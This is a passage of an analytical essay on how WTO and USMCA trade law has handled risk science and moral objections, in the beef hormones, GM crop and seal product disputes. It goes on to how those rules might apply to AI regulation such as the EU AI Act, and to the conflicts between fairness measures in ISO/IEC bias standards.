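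There was hardly any evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada had information about the drug but declined to submit it, saying that it was confidential. The EU argued that MGA mimics progesterone and that the cancer agency's findings on that group of hormones should therefore count, but no study before the panel showed how similar MGA and progesterone were. The judges upheld the finding that the EU had no risk assessment for MGA. In effect, the EU lost for lack of data while the exporting countries withheld theirs. Article 5.7 exists for gaps of this sort, but the EU had told the panel that it was not relying on that article.

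### Precaution needs an assessment too

The EU invoked the precautionary principle, which it described as a general rule of international law. It argued that a government can act before all scientists agree about a risk, and that governments need not all judge the risk in the same way. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a legal principle, while Canada thought it might become one.

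The Appellate Body declined to settle that question. It held that the treaty already allowed for precaution through Article 5.7 and each country's right to choose stricter protection. It added that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments act cautiously when a harm could be irreversible. But the treaty did not let countries use precaution to justify breaking its other rules, so a cautious government still needed either a risk assessment or a provisional measure that met the conditions of Article 5.7.

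In the first section's calculation, a country that greatly fears a missed harm can set its threshold t as low as it likes, and nobody at the WTO may require it to raise t. However, it cannot use that fear to estimate p, the probability of harm. The EU may well have had good reasons for a very low t, but the judges found that it had not given enough evidence about p, even though they did not ask for a number.

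### Minority science and careless farmers

On other points the Appellate Body read Article 5.1 less strictly than the panel had. The panel had required the scientific conclusions implied by the ban to match those in the EU's studies. The Appellate Body required only that the assessment "reasonably support" the measure. It said an assessment may present a minority view alongside the mainstream one, and a government acting in good faith may rely on the minority view if it comes from qualified and respected scientists. It considered this especially defensible when a risk is life-threatening and seems imminent. The ban still failed, because Lucier was the EU's only dissenting scientist who had addressed residues in meat.

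The panel had also defined risk assessment narrowly, as a scientific exercise free of social value judgements, and assigned everything else to risk management. It therefore excluded from the assessment the chance that farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would fail to catch them. The judges pointed out that the term "risk management" appears nowhere in the SPS Agreement. They wrote that the risk to be assessed includes risk "in the real world where people live and work and die". Most of the studies had found the hormones safe on the assumption that users followed good practice, which left open whether misuse was safe.

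This part of the ruling departs from the separation that Codex tries to maintain. Under WTO law, an assessor can consider how people actually behave as well as how a molecule behaves. The EU could have benefited from this, but it had not assessed the danger of misuse. A European Parliament committee had examined misuse in the 1980s, but the EU did not submit the underlying evidence. A study from a 1995 conference offered only a framework for analysing it.

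The Appellate Body cleared the EU of disguised protectionism. The panel had inferred that the ban served to protect European beef producers, because the EU allowed unlimited residues of carbadox and olaquindox, two growth promoters for pigs, but no residues of the hormones. The Appellate Body disagreed because European farmers were under the same ban, and the record contained ample evidence of scandals over black-market drugs, consumer demand for drug-free meat and public anxiety about cancer.

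The judges also refused to compare added hormones with those that occur naturally in meat and other foods. They reasoned that the comparison was absurd because regulating natural hormones would require a government to interfere too heavily with nature and daily life. A toxicologist could object that oestradiol is the same molecule whatever its source. The judges were distinguishing a risk that someone adds on purpose from one that comes with ordinary food. Many people would make the same distinction, but it isn't based on chemistry.

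### Retaliation and a second ban

The EU kept its ban. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators authorised retaliation worth 116.8 million US dollars a year for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year for Canada. Both countries imposed 100 per cent duties on selected European goods, and the American list included Roquefort cheese.

Meanwhile the EU looked for the evidence it had lacked. Researchers carried out 17 studies between 1998 and 2001, and a European scientific committee issued three opinions. In 2003 the EU adopted a law that permanently banned oestradiol, which the committee judged could both start and promote tumours, and provisionally banned the other five hormones. The EU described its level of protection as "no (avoidable) risk" from DNA-damaging substances that people deliberately add to food.

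The EU then asked the WTO to rule that the United States and Canada should lift their duties. USTR's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008), an oral statement to the Appellate Body, argued that the EU had merely repackaged the old ban. The panel had largely agreed with the United States about the science, but the Appellate Body found serious faults in how the panel had reached its view.

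### Two experts with a stake in the answer

The panel needed scientific advice to evaluate the new studies. The parties and three international bodies suggested 71 experts, of whom 35 were available and sent in their details. At least one party objected to every one of the 35 except one. The panel chose six, including two longtime members of JECFA: Jacques Boisseau, a former head of France's veterinary medicines agency, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. When JECFA reassessed the three natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired the meeting and Boobis was one of its two rapporteurs. The EU objected to both because its new assessment called JECFA's approach unsuitable and JECFA's data outdated.

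The panel replied that it needed people who knew JECFA's work closely, and that scientists are used to changing their minds when new evidence appears. But besides asking Boisseau and Boobis to explain that work, it asked them whether the EU's assessment was adequate, and in several answers Boisseau judged the assessment against JECFA's conclusions. Boisseau answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions and Boobis answered 45, while none of the other four experts answered more than 31.

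The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing by consulting two experts who had helped to produce JECFA's assessments. The judges thought such experts would naturally tend to defend those assessments against a rival assessment that rejected them. They did not doubt either man's competence, and they expected experts to hold strong views. Canada argued that JECFA's reports are the joint work of many scientists, so no individual has much at stake. The judges answered that anyone who takes part in a consensus is likely to identify with it, and that these two had held leading roles. They dismissed the EU's complaint about Boobis's links to pharmaceutical companies because the EU had produced no evidence connecting those companies with makers of veterinary drugs.

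The decision is convincing on fairness, but it makes experts harder to find. The panel counted only six available candidates with extensive experience of risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each. In a small field, the people who know a drug best may be those who wrote the international assessment of it. The judges acknowledged the difficulty but said it could not override a party's right to impartial advice. Their reasoning still seems to let a panel ask JECFA's members what they did and why, as long as it does not also ask them to judge the competing assessment.

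### A coherent assessment or a correct one?

In 1998 the EU wanted panels to uphold any reasonable scientific judgement by a national authority. The Appellate Body refused, but it did not want panels to redo the science either, and asked them for an "objective assessment of the facts". Ten years later it explained that a panel reviewing a risk assessment should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it, not whether it is correct.

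The panel first identifies the science the government relied on and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. A minority view is acceptable if the work is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field. The panel then asks whether that evidence sufficiently supports the government's conclusions and whether the results justify the measure. It can consult experts at each stage, but it should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

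The argument over oestradiol is a good test of this approach. The European committee concluded that the hormone damages DNA and that no safe threshold could be set. Boobis thought it causes cancer only through its hormonal action, which would need far larger doses than people get from meat. Another of the panel's experts, Vincent Cogliano, said that neither the European position nor the American and Canadian one "has been demonstrated by the scientific evidence". Each side interpreted the same data with a different assumption. Regulators faced the same problem with low doses of dioxin.

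The panel ruled against the EU after reviewing the experts' opinions, sometimes following the majority and sometimes the answer it found most specific and best supported. Under the Appellate Body's approach, it should have started with the EU's own assessment and asked whether respectable scientists supported the EU's assumption, even if most preferred another. It would then have had to consider Cogliano's evidence seriously, because a cautious government may legitimately rely on an assumption that the data do not rule out.

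The Appellate Body also disagreed with the United States and Canada, which wanted policy choices kept out of the assessment. It held that a country seeking stricter protection may need different research from that behind an international standard, so its chosen level of protection can affect the assessment's scope or method. That choice must not make the assessment less rigorous or decide its result in advance. Douglas makes a similar distinction about values in research.

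Misuse of the hormones also came up again. In 2002 the European committee had reported experiments in which misplaced implants or wrong doses left between two and several hundred times as much oestradiol in the tissues of treated cattle as in untreated meat. The panel had decided that it did not need to consider this evidence, which the judges called an error. They agreed with the panel that the EU had to assess the specific risk from residues in meat. The EU would only need to show that the residues could contribute to the harm, without calculating their share.

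The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both the permanent and the provisional ban, but it did not declare either lawful. The judges could not complete the analysis, so the question of compliance remained open and the duties stayed in force. USTR's *WTO's Appellate Body Vindicates Continued U.S. Imposition of Sanctions* (2008) presented the ruling as a US victory. It was right that the sanctions could continue, but the judges had not endorsed the US view of the hormones.

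### Settlement by beef quota

No later panel decided the scientific question. In May 2009 the EU and the United States agreed on a quota instead. The EU would admit 20,000 tonnes of high-quality beef a year duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes in 2012, provided the cattle had received no growth hormones. In return, the United States gave up its retaliatory duties in stages. Canada reached a similar agreement in 2011. Exporters in Australia, Uruguay and elsewhere could also use the quota and took a growing share of it, so in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years.

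The settlement gave American ranchers who raised cattle without hormones a better market in Europe and freed European food producers from the duties. It did not require either side to change its mind about the science, or anyone to establish whether hormone residues in beef can cause cancer. The EU still bans the hormones, as Bevilacqua notes, and American farmers may still use them.

The EU could also afford to hold out for ten years. Bevilacqua observes that a country can keep a measure the WTO has condemned if it can bear the cost of retaliation, though the threat of losing trade remains a powerful deterrent. A poorer country with the same fears and evidence might have had to open its market.

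### Can judges review risk science without taking a side?

Legal scholars began arguing about this soon after the first ruling. In *Keeping the WTO from Becoming the World Trans-Science Organization* (1998), Vern Walker argued that assessors have to fill gaps in scientific evidence with policy choices. A panel that fills them in its own way takes over a choice that belongs to the government, so Walker wanted panels to defer to governments on how to handle uncertainty. Robert Howse was more hopeful about review in *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* (2000). Howse thought a duty to produce scientific evidence need not override democratic decisions and could improve them, because citizens can debate a risk more sensibly when their government has to explain what it knows.

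The 2008 ruling lets a government choose among respectable assumptions, as Walker wanted, but requires it to put its reasoning on the record, which Howse valued. The danger is that a determined government will nearly always find a qualified scientist who shares its fears. The requirement for specific evidence offers some protection. In 1998 the EU could cite plenty of scientists who thought that hormones cause cancer, but it lost because hardly any of them had studied meat from treated cattle.

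Judges still have to decide questions that the evidence leaves open, such as how specific a study must be and which dissenting scientists are respectable. The outcome for MGA depended on who had to produce the missing data, and the contrast between natural and added hormones depended on a view about which risks governments should be expected to control. Fair judges might decide these questions differently, even though each could explain the decision.

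The treaty also favours some values over others. It lets a country be as cautious as it likes about health, but Article 5.1 gives no weight to a mere preference for meat produced without drugs. The Appellate Body accepted that European consumers sincerely wanted such meat and relied on this when it rejected the charge of protectionism, but it could not uphold the ban on that basis. The WTO's review is therefore more neutral about how cautious a government is than about whether it also cares how farmers raise animals.

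Bevilacqua grounds legitimacy in procedure, with countries sharing principles and procedural guarantees while national regulators keep considerable discretion over substance. The ruling on Boisseau and Boobis fits this approach well. Governments that disagree about hormones can still agree that nobody should judge a challenge to their own work. Such a rule would have given the EU less reason to distrust the answer on whether oestradiol has a safe dose, although it would not have settled the scientific question.

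### Who hears appeals now

The Appellate Body can no longer apply these rules to new cases because it has no members. The United States accused it of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019 it had fewer than the three members needed to hear an appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. Panels still hear disputes and are likely to consult the hormone rulings, but a country that loses can prevent the WTO from adopting the panel's report by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

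In 2020 the EU, Canada, China and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Three arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between its participants, but the United States has not joined. If Canada challenged the hormone ban again, arbitrators could check how a panel had treated the science and chosen its experts. If the United States challenged it, either side could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing, unless they had agreed beforehand to accept the panel's report or send any appeal to arbitration.

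## Genetically modified crops, seal products and the trade rules for AI

The EU could not defend its hormone ban at the WTO by arguing that many Europeans dislike the use of drugs to fatten cattle. Other trade rules allow restrictions based on moral objections, and in 2014 the EU relied on them to defend a ban on seal products. It had more success than governments had in two disputes over genetically modified (GM) crops, where they were expected to support their restrictions with science. AI laws mostly fall outside the SPS Agreement, so the rules that apply to them require less scientific proof and let governments rely more on values.

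### Europe's delayed approvals

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and August 2003. Several member states had said they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also told the WTO panel that the European moratorium had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries. The EU replied that it was defending every government's right to assess such products carefully before allowing their sale.

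The panel's 2006 ruling, known as *EC–Biotech*, treated the moratorium as a matter of procedure, because the EU had put off deciding whether GM crops were too dangerous. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, the panel did not count the delay as an SPS measure because the EU had not used it to achieve its level of protection. The delay therefore did not have to be based on a risk assessment. But the SPS Agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* reports that the panel found the EU had breached this rule for 24 of the 27 products at issue.

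The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that caution took time. The panel held that a government must eventually reach a decision. A cautious government could refuse a product, approve it with conditions or restrict it provisionally, if it met the treaty's requirements. Exporting countries could then have challenged the reasons for the decision, which they could not do while it was delayed indefinitely.

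The panel treated the national bans differently. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans on products the EU had already approved. These were SPS measures, so they needed a risk assessment, and the panel found that none was based on one. The six governments could not rely on the rule for provisional measures either, because there was enough evidence for an assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products and found the risk acceptable.

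The panel was careful not to give a verdict on GM food, although news reports often presented the case as one. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a lawyer's summary of the interim ruling, lists questions the panel said it had not examined, including whether GM products are safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones, whether the EU may require approval before sale, and whether its scientific committees had reached the right conclusions. The main reason, according to the trade lawyer quoted in *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006), is that the complaining countries had not raised these questions. A government that thought GM crops unsafe could therefore accept the whole ruling without changing its mind, although it would have to put its reasons in a form that others could examine.

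The EU settled with Canada in 2009 and with Argentina in 2010. The American complaint remained on the WTO's agenda in April 2026, when the EU presented another status report, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Since 2015, EU law has allowed member states to keep GM crops out of their fields for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without disputing the EU's safety assessment. The law covers only cultivation, not sale, but it lets governments state objections they would once have had to present as doubts about safety.

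### Corn and tortillas in Mexico

In February 2023 a Mexican presidential decree banned GM corn in tortillas and masa, the dough used to make them. It also required government agencies to gradually replace GM corn in other foods and in animal feed. Mexico already kept GM corn out of its fields but imported large quantities from the United States, which challenged the decree under the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement (USMCA). That agreement has a chapter on food, animal and plant health, with obligations much like those in the SPS Agreement.

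Mexico argued that its people eat far more corn than most others, much of it lightly processed, so safety assessments based on foreign diets could underestimate their exposure to GM corn and to residues of weedkillers such as glyphosate. It also feared that GM plants would cross with the native varieties that Mexican farmers have bred and resown for generations. It argued that those varieties are part of the culture of Indigenous peoples, whom it had a duty to protect. To support these last two points, it invoked the agreement's exceptions for public morals, the conservation of natural resources and obligations to Indigenous peoples.

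The panel ruled for the United States on all seven of its claims on 20 December 2024, as USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* notes. It found that Mexico had based its measures neither on relevant international standards nor on a suitable risk assessment, and that none of the exceptions justified them. But it accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine, and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment and talks with its trading partners.

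This was reasonable advice about diet. Like China in the Codex dispute over lung, Mexico could support its argument with data. Its scientists could measure how much corn people eat and what it contains, then estimate the risk to someone who eats tortillas at every meal. The agreement allowed Mexico to do this assessment.

The advice is less helpful on native maize. Scientists can estimate how often GM plants will cross with native ones and whether the offspring will grow differently. But a farmer who regards a native variety as an inheritance may object to any foreign gene in it, even a harmless one, and estimates of harm cannot resolve that objection. Wise (2025), in *Mexico’s constitutional amendment bans plantings of GMO corn*, criticises the panel for dismissing the risk of "genetic pollution". The decree was also open to criticism on this point, because a rule about what millers put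 into tortilla dough protects native fields only indirectly, since a kernel has to grow before it can spread its genes.

The Mexican government publicly disagreed with the ruling but said it would comply. Beveridge & Diamond's *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn* reports that the government revoked the relevant parts of the decree on 5 February 2025. Six weeks later, Mexico amended its constitution to require farmers to grow corn free of certain genetic modifications. ISAAA's *Mexico Issues Constitutional Decree Banning GM Corn* (2025) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum defended the change on grounds of biodiversity, food sovereignty and health. The amendment turned an existing practice into constitutional law. It also requires that other uses of genetically modified corn not threaten biosafety or health, but this wording leaves the status of imported grain unclear.

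Mexico's corn imports have not fallen so far. The United States sold Mexico $5.6 billion of corn in 2024, and in June 2026 the US agriculture department expected Mexican corn imports to set new records, according to El Economista's *México batirá récord de importaciones de maíz en 2026 y 2027* (2026). Mexico would take a considerable risk by testing the unclear wording on imported grain. The Rio Times' *Mexico Says USMCA Trade Pact Lasts 10 Years* (2026) reports that the United States has declined to extend the USMCA for 16 years, so the three countries must now review it every year.

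### The ban on seal products

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products, such as fur, oil and meat. It said that many Europeans found the way hunters killed seals cruel, and did not want to support the trade by buying the products or to see them on sale. It did not argue that the products harmed buyers. Canada and Norway, which both have commercial seal hunts, challenged the ban.

The ban fell under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. Article XX of the GATT lets a government break the treaty's other rules for certain purposes, and paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals". Earlier WTO panels had taken public morals to mean a community's standards of right and wrong, which may differ between countries. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, notes that the complaining countries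 did not directly dispute that protecting animals was a moral matter in Europe.

Canada argued that the EU had to show a risk to its public morals, much as a government that restricts a food has to show a risk to health. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that scientific methods can help identify a danger to health but are of little use in identifying a moral standard. The panel had instead looked for evidence of what Europeans believed, and found it mainly in the law's text and legislative history.

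Canada also pointed out that the EU tolerated suffering in its own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. Such inconsistency can count against a government under the SPS Agreement, but the Appellate Body held that Article XX(a) does not require consistency. Governments may choose different levels of protection "even when responding to similar interests of moral concern" (quoted in *There's No "Consistency" Requirement for Animal Welfare and Public Morals*, 2014). Many people care more about seals than about pigs, and WTO judges have no basis for telling them they are wrong.

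Facts still mattered to one part of the test, whether the ban was necessary. The judges weighed the importance of the ban's aim, its contribution to that aim and its effect on trade, and then looked for a less restrictive alternative. Canada and Norway proposed that the EU admit products from hunts that inspectors had certified as humane. The panel doubted that anyone could reliably monitor hunters scattered across the sea ice, and the Appellate Body upheld its conclusion that the alternative was not reasonably available. The EU had not claimed that seal products were toxic, so the relevant evidence concerned hunting conditions and how quickly seals die.

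The EU lost on the exceptions to the ban, which allowed products from hunts by Inuit and other Indigenous communities and from small hunts meant to protect fish stocks. The opening paragraph of Article XX, known as the chapeau, forbids governments to apply even a justified measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries. In practice, the Indigenous exception mainly benefited hunters in Greenland. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the Appellate Body found that the EU had not properly compared the suffering in Indigenous hunts with that in commercial ones, and had done more to help Greenland's hunters qualify than to help Indigenous hunters elsewhere. The exception for protecting fish stocks also treated Canadian and Norwegian products worse than European ones, according to the WTO's summary.

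The EU had a respectable reason to exempt Inuit communities, for whom hunting is a livelihood and a tradition. But a seal can suffer as much in an Indigenous hunt as in a commercial one, so the exception did not follow from the moral concern the EU had relied on. In 2015 the EU kept the ban but removed the exception for protecting fish stocks and tied the Indigenous one more closely to animal welfare.

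### Could any government call its trade barrier moral?

After this ruling, a government that invokes public morals largely defines them for itself. It need not prove a risk or treat similar moral problems alike. A government could try to exploit this to protect its own producers by raising moral objections to their foreign competitors' goods. The danger is greater than under the SPS Agreement because scientific studies, which an exporter can commission to challenge a claim about cancer, are of little use against a claim about decency.

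Governments have nevertheless lost trade disputes in which they invoked public morals. The United States did so to defend its ban on foreign online gambling, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the government had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. China defended its controls on imported books and films in the same way, but in 2009 the Appellate Body held that they were not necessary, partly because the government could have reviewed the content itself without restricting who could import it. In 2020 a panel rejected the US argument that tariffs on Chinese goods protected American morals against theft and unfair competition, finding that the United States had not adequately explained how taxing those particular products served that purpose.

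The judges in these cases looked at whether the measure served its stated purpose and whether it spared domestic producers or favoured certain countries, without having to decide whether the government was sincere. A protectionist measure will often fail one of these tests. The tests are weaker when a rule applies to everyone on paper but domestic firms already comply with it. A ban on seal fur, for example, could help European mink farmers without containing any exception for them.

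The worry about protectionism is therefore justified, but it is not a reason to require that every restriction rest on science. The EU moratorium shows that a government can also use an unfinished safety review as a pretext. The United States had fought the EU over both hormones and GM crops, but it had relied on public morals itself in the gambling dispute. After the seal ruling, according to a USTR statement, it told WTO members that they needed room to define public morals in the context of their own societies.

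### Which trade rules cover an AI product?

If a country regulates AI as a product, for example in a toy, a car or a medical scanner, the main treaty is the TBT Agreement. It covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how producers make it. Most AI regulations would not come under the SPS Agreement, which covers risks such as pests, diseases and contaminants in food.

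Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, technical regulations must not restrict trade more than is necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. The article lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, health, safety and the environment, but the list is open, so a government can argue for other objectives. The seal panel accepted public moral concern as one, but its findings under the article lost their legal effect when the Appellate Body decided that the TBT Agreement did not apply to the ban.

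Unlike the SPS Agreement, Article 2.2 does not require a risk assessment. It lists "available scientific and technical information" as one relevant consideration, along with others such as a product's intended use. A government must still take the risk seriously, but a dispute is more likely to be about whether a milder rule would work as well. For instance, if a country required its own laboratories to test every AI toy, an exporter could argue that testing by equally competent foreign laboratories would protect children just as well.

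Article 2.4 requires governments to use a relevant international standard as a basis for their regulations if one exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve their objective. Effectiveness depends on the regulating country's objective, not the drafters'. Suppose an international standard for AI toys tests only whether they give children dangerous instructions, while a country also wants to stop them from encouraging emotional dependence. That country could accept every test result and still argue that the standard is ineffective for its purpose. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the Appellate Body also placed the burden of proof on the complaining country, which must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate. A country with unusual values therefore has a better chance of departing from an international standard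 under Article 2.4 than under the SPS Agreement.

Unlike the SPS Agreement, which names Codex, the TBT Agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count. In 2012, in a dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body partly clarified which bodies qualify. It held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant institutions of every WTO member. The tuna standard failed because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. Standards from ISO and IEC would probably qualify, but a testing method agreed by a closed group of national AI institutes probably would not, regardless of its quality.

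The tuna test concerns who may take part, so it is close to the procedural sense of neutrality. It does not establish whether a standard rests on good evidence or whether its drafters have explained their value judgements. Under the sardine ruling, a standard need not have been adopted by consensus either. A value judgement that a majority writes into an ISO standard could therefore carry legal weight against countries that opposed it. Their main protection would be to show that they were pursuing a different objective.

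The seal case also limits what the TBT Agreement covers, because the Appellate Body found that the ban was not a technical regulation. The ban depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why, not on the product's characteristics. *A Comment and Epilogue*, a commentary on the ruling, concludes more broadly that rules based on criteria unrelated to the product may fall outside the agreement. A law that excluded an AI system because of its developer's nationality could fall outside it for the same reason, and the government would then have to defend the law under the GATT or the rules on services. Laws that set out how developers must organise their safety work, but specify nothing about the product, are harder to classify.

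### When AI is a service

Many people use AI without buying a product, through a website or workplace software that sends requests to a model running on computers in another country. Trade lawyers would probably treat this as a service under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the Korean trade official 고 (2026) argues that the TBT Agreement was designed for tangible goods with stable properties, whereas AI can be both a good and a service and can change over time. An inspector who has tested one kettle can expect the next one from the same factory to behave the same way, but a developer can alter an AI system after its assessment without touching the device it runs on.

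The GATS constrains countries less than the treaties on goods do. Its duties to open a market and to treat foreign firms like domestic ones apply only in sectors where a country has committed to them, and countries made many of those commitments in the 1990s, before companies sold access to chatbots. Its exceptions cover public morals, public order, health and privacy, among other purposes.

| Rules | What they cover | What a government may have to show | Role of international standards |
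|---|---|---|---|
| SPS Agreement | Food, animal and plant health measures | A risk assessment, or grounds for a provisional measure | A stricter rule needs scientific justification |
| TBT Agreement | Mandatory rules on product characteristics | A legitimate objective and no needless restriction of trade | Governments must use them unless they are ineffective or inappropriate |
| GATT, Article XX(a) | Breaches of the basic rules on goods | That the measure is necessary for public morals and does not discriminate arbitrarily | No set role |
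| GATS | Services, probably including online AI | Depends on the country's promises; moral and public order exceptions apply | Relevant when judging some domestic rules |

The gambling case shows how the GATS could apply to AI. According to the Appellate Body, the United States had unintentionally included gambling when it promised to open its market for recreational services. Banning online gambling supplied from abroad broke that promise. A country that has opened its market for computer services might likewise find that its commitment covers AI if it blocks a foreign model. It would then have to show that its moral or public order rules apply equally to domestic models.

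### The EU AI Act at the WTO

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most prominent law to raise these questions. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have them assessed for compliance before sale. *고*'s article focuses on this procedure because the TBT Agreement has separate rules against assessment procedures that discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles to trade. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the Act under both treaties, since the Act applies to AI systems whether they reach users as goods or as services.

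The TBT Agreement requires governments to notify other members of a draft regulation that may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act in November 2021, while it could still change the text. Members can comment on a notified draft and raise a specific trade concern in the TBT committee, where the regulating government is expected to respond. Azevedo (2025) uses the Act as a case study of this system and considers how notification and shared standards could keep national AI rules from diverging.

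Governments have already used the procedure against a related EU law. WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists China's concern about the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include software. Such a concern leads to questions and answers in the committee, not a ruling. No WTO panel has yet decided whether an AI safety law restricts trade more than necessary, or which international AI standards a government must use.

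## Fairness standards for AI in ISO, IEC and the European Union

Trade law encourages governments to base their technical rules on international standards. For AI, the main committee that writes them is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. One of its subjects is bias, which can lead an AI system to reject capable job applicants from one group more often than those from another. Countries disagree about what fair treatment requires, and their discrimination laws reflect this, so it is hard to defend a claim that standards on bias are neutral. The European Union is writing its own AI standards, partly because it found some of the international ones unsuitable for its law.

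### The ISO/IEC committee and its report on bias

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and other organisations. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Each participating country has one vote. A full international standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Developing a standard usually takes 18 months to three years. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

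The committee also publishes technical reports, which provide information, set no requirements and need only a simple majority to be approved. One of them, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021), defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which need not be bad. Software that separates safe loans from risky ones has to treat applicants differently. A self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants is biased in this sense, but the bias is harmless if the car avoids both equally well. A voice assistant that fails to recognise people with speech impairments does harm them.

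Roberts and Ziosi write that TR 24027 presents bias as one kind of inaccuracy and does not address fairness directly. The claim about bias fits much of the document, which covers unrepresentative samples, poor labels and missing data, all of which can cause wrong predictions. The claim about fairness is overstated. TR 24027 describes fairness as treatment that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination, and it lists several ways to measure it. But it does not settle whose beliefs and norms count. Developers are expected to define suitable criteria and analyse the trade-offs, and TR 24027 then offers methods for finding bias by those criteria.

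This restraint makes the report easier to use in countries with different laws. Singapore Standards eShop's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), for example, lists it as a current national technical reference. The restraint also leaves developers with a choice they often cannot settle with more data.

### Why a classifier cannot be fair by every measure

The measures in TR 24027 include equalized odds, which requires the same error rates in every group, and demographic parity, which requires the same share of favourable decisions in every group. Many developers also want a score, such as a "high risk" label, to be equally reliable for every group. These aims conflict when base rates differ, meaning that the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another.

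Suppose an employer uses software to reject applicants who would fail its training course. Two groups of 1,000 people each apply. In group A 500 would fail, compared with 200 in group B, perhaps because group A went to worse schools. The supplier offers two versions, which differ only in how readily they reject people from group B.

| | Version 1, group A | Version 1, group B | Version 2, group A | Version 2, group B |
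|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants who would have failed | 400 | 160 | 400 | 128 |
| Rejected applicants who would have passed | 100 | 160 | 100 | 32 |
| Share of capable applicants rejected | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of future failures accepted | 20% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 68% | 50% | 84% |

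Version 1 has the same error rates in both groups, but a rejection is less reliable in group B, where half of the rejected applicants would have passed. Version 2 makes rejections equally reliable but rejects capable applicants from group A five times as often as those from group B.

A short calculation shows that no adjustment of the software removes the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that would fail, c the share of those people whom the software catches, and v the share of rejections that are right. The software correctly rejects a fraction pc of the group. For each correct rejection it makes (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong rejections by the share of people who would pass, 1 − p, gives the rate f at which it rejects capable applicants:

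f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If v is the same in both groups but p differs, then f and c cannot both be the same, unless the software makes no wrong rejections or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A risk score can satisfy both kinds of fairness only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

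Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that it had labelled 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because each side used a different measure of fairness.

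The proof is neutral, since anyone can check it whatever their politics. The conflict matters less when base rates are close, and better predictions also reduce it. For example, if 21 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would fail, software that rejects 64 per cent of them and is right in 80 per cent of its rejections would reject 4.3 per cent of capable applicants in group A and 4.0 per cent in group B. Few people would object to that gap.

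When the base rates are as far apart as in the table, somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to require. Capable applicants from group A can object that version 2 treats them worse than equally capable people from group B. The employer can answer that it rejects people from both groups on equally good evidence. A government that wants the two groups to get jobs at similar rates will dislike both versions. The base rate may also depend on a judgement. If the examiners on the training course grade group A too harshly, the true number of failures is below 500, but nobody could tell from the formula.

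### Who writes the standards

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them, and staff of rival organisations. They chose interviewees to cover a range of views, so the study cannot show how common each view is. An ISO grant paid for the research, though many of the findings are unflattering to ISO.

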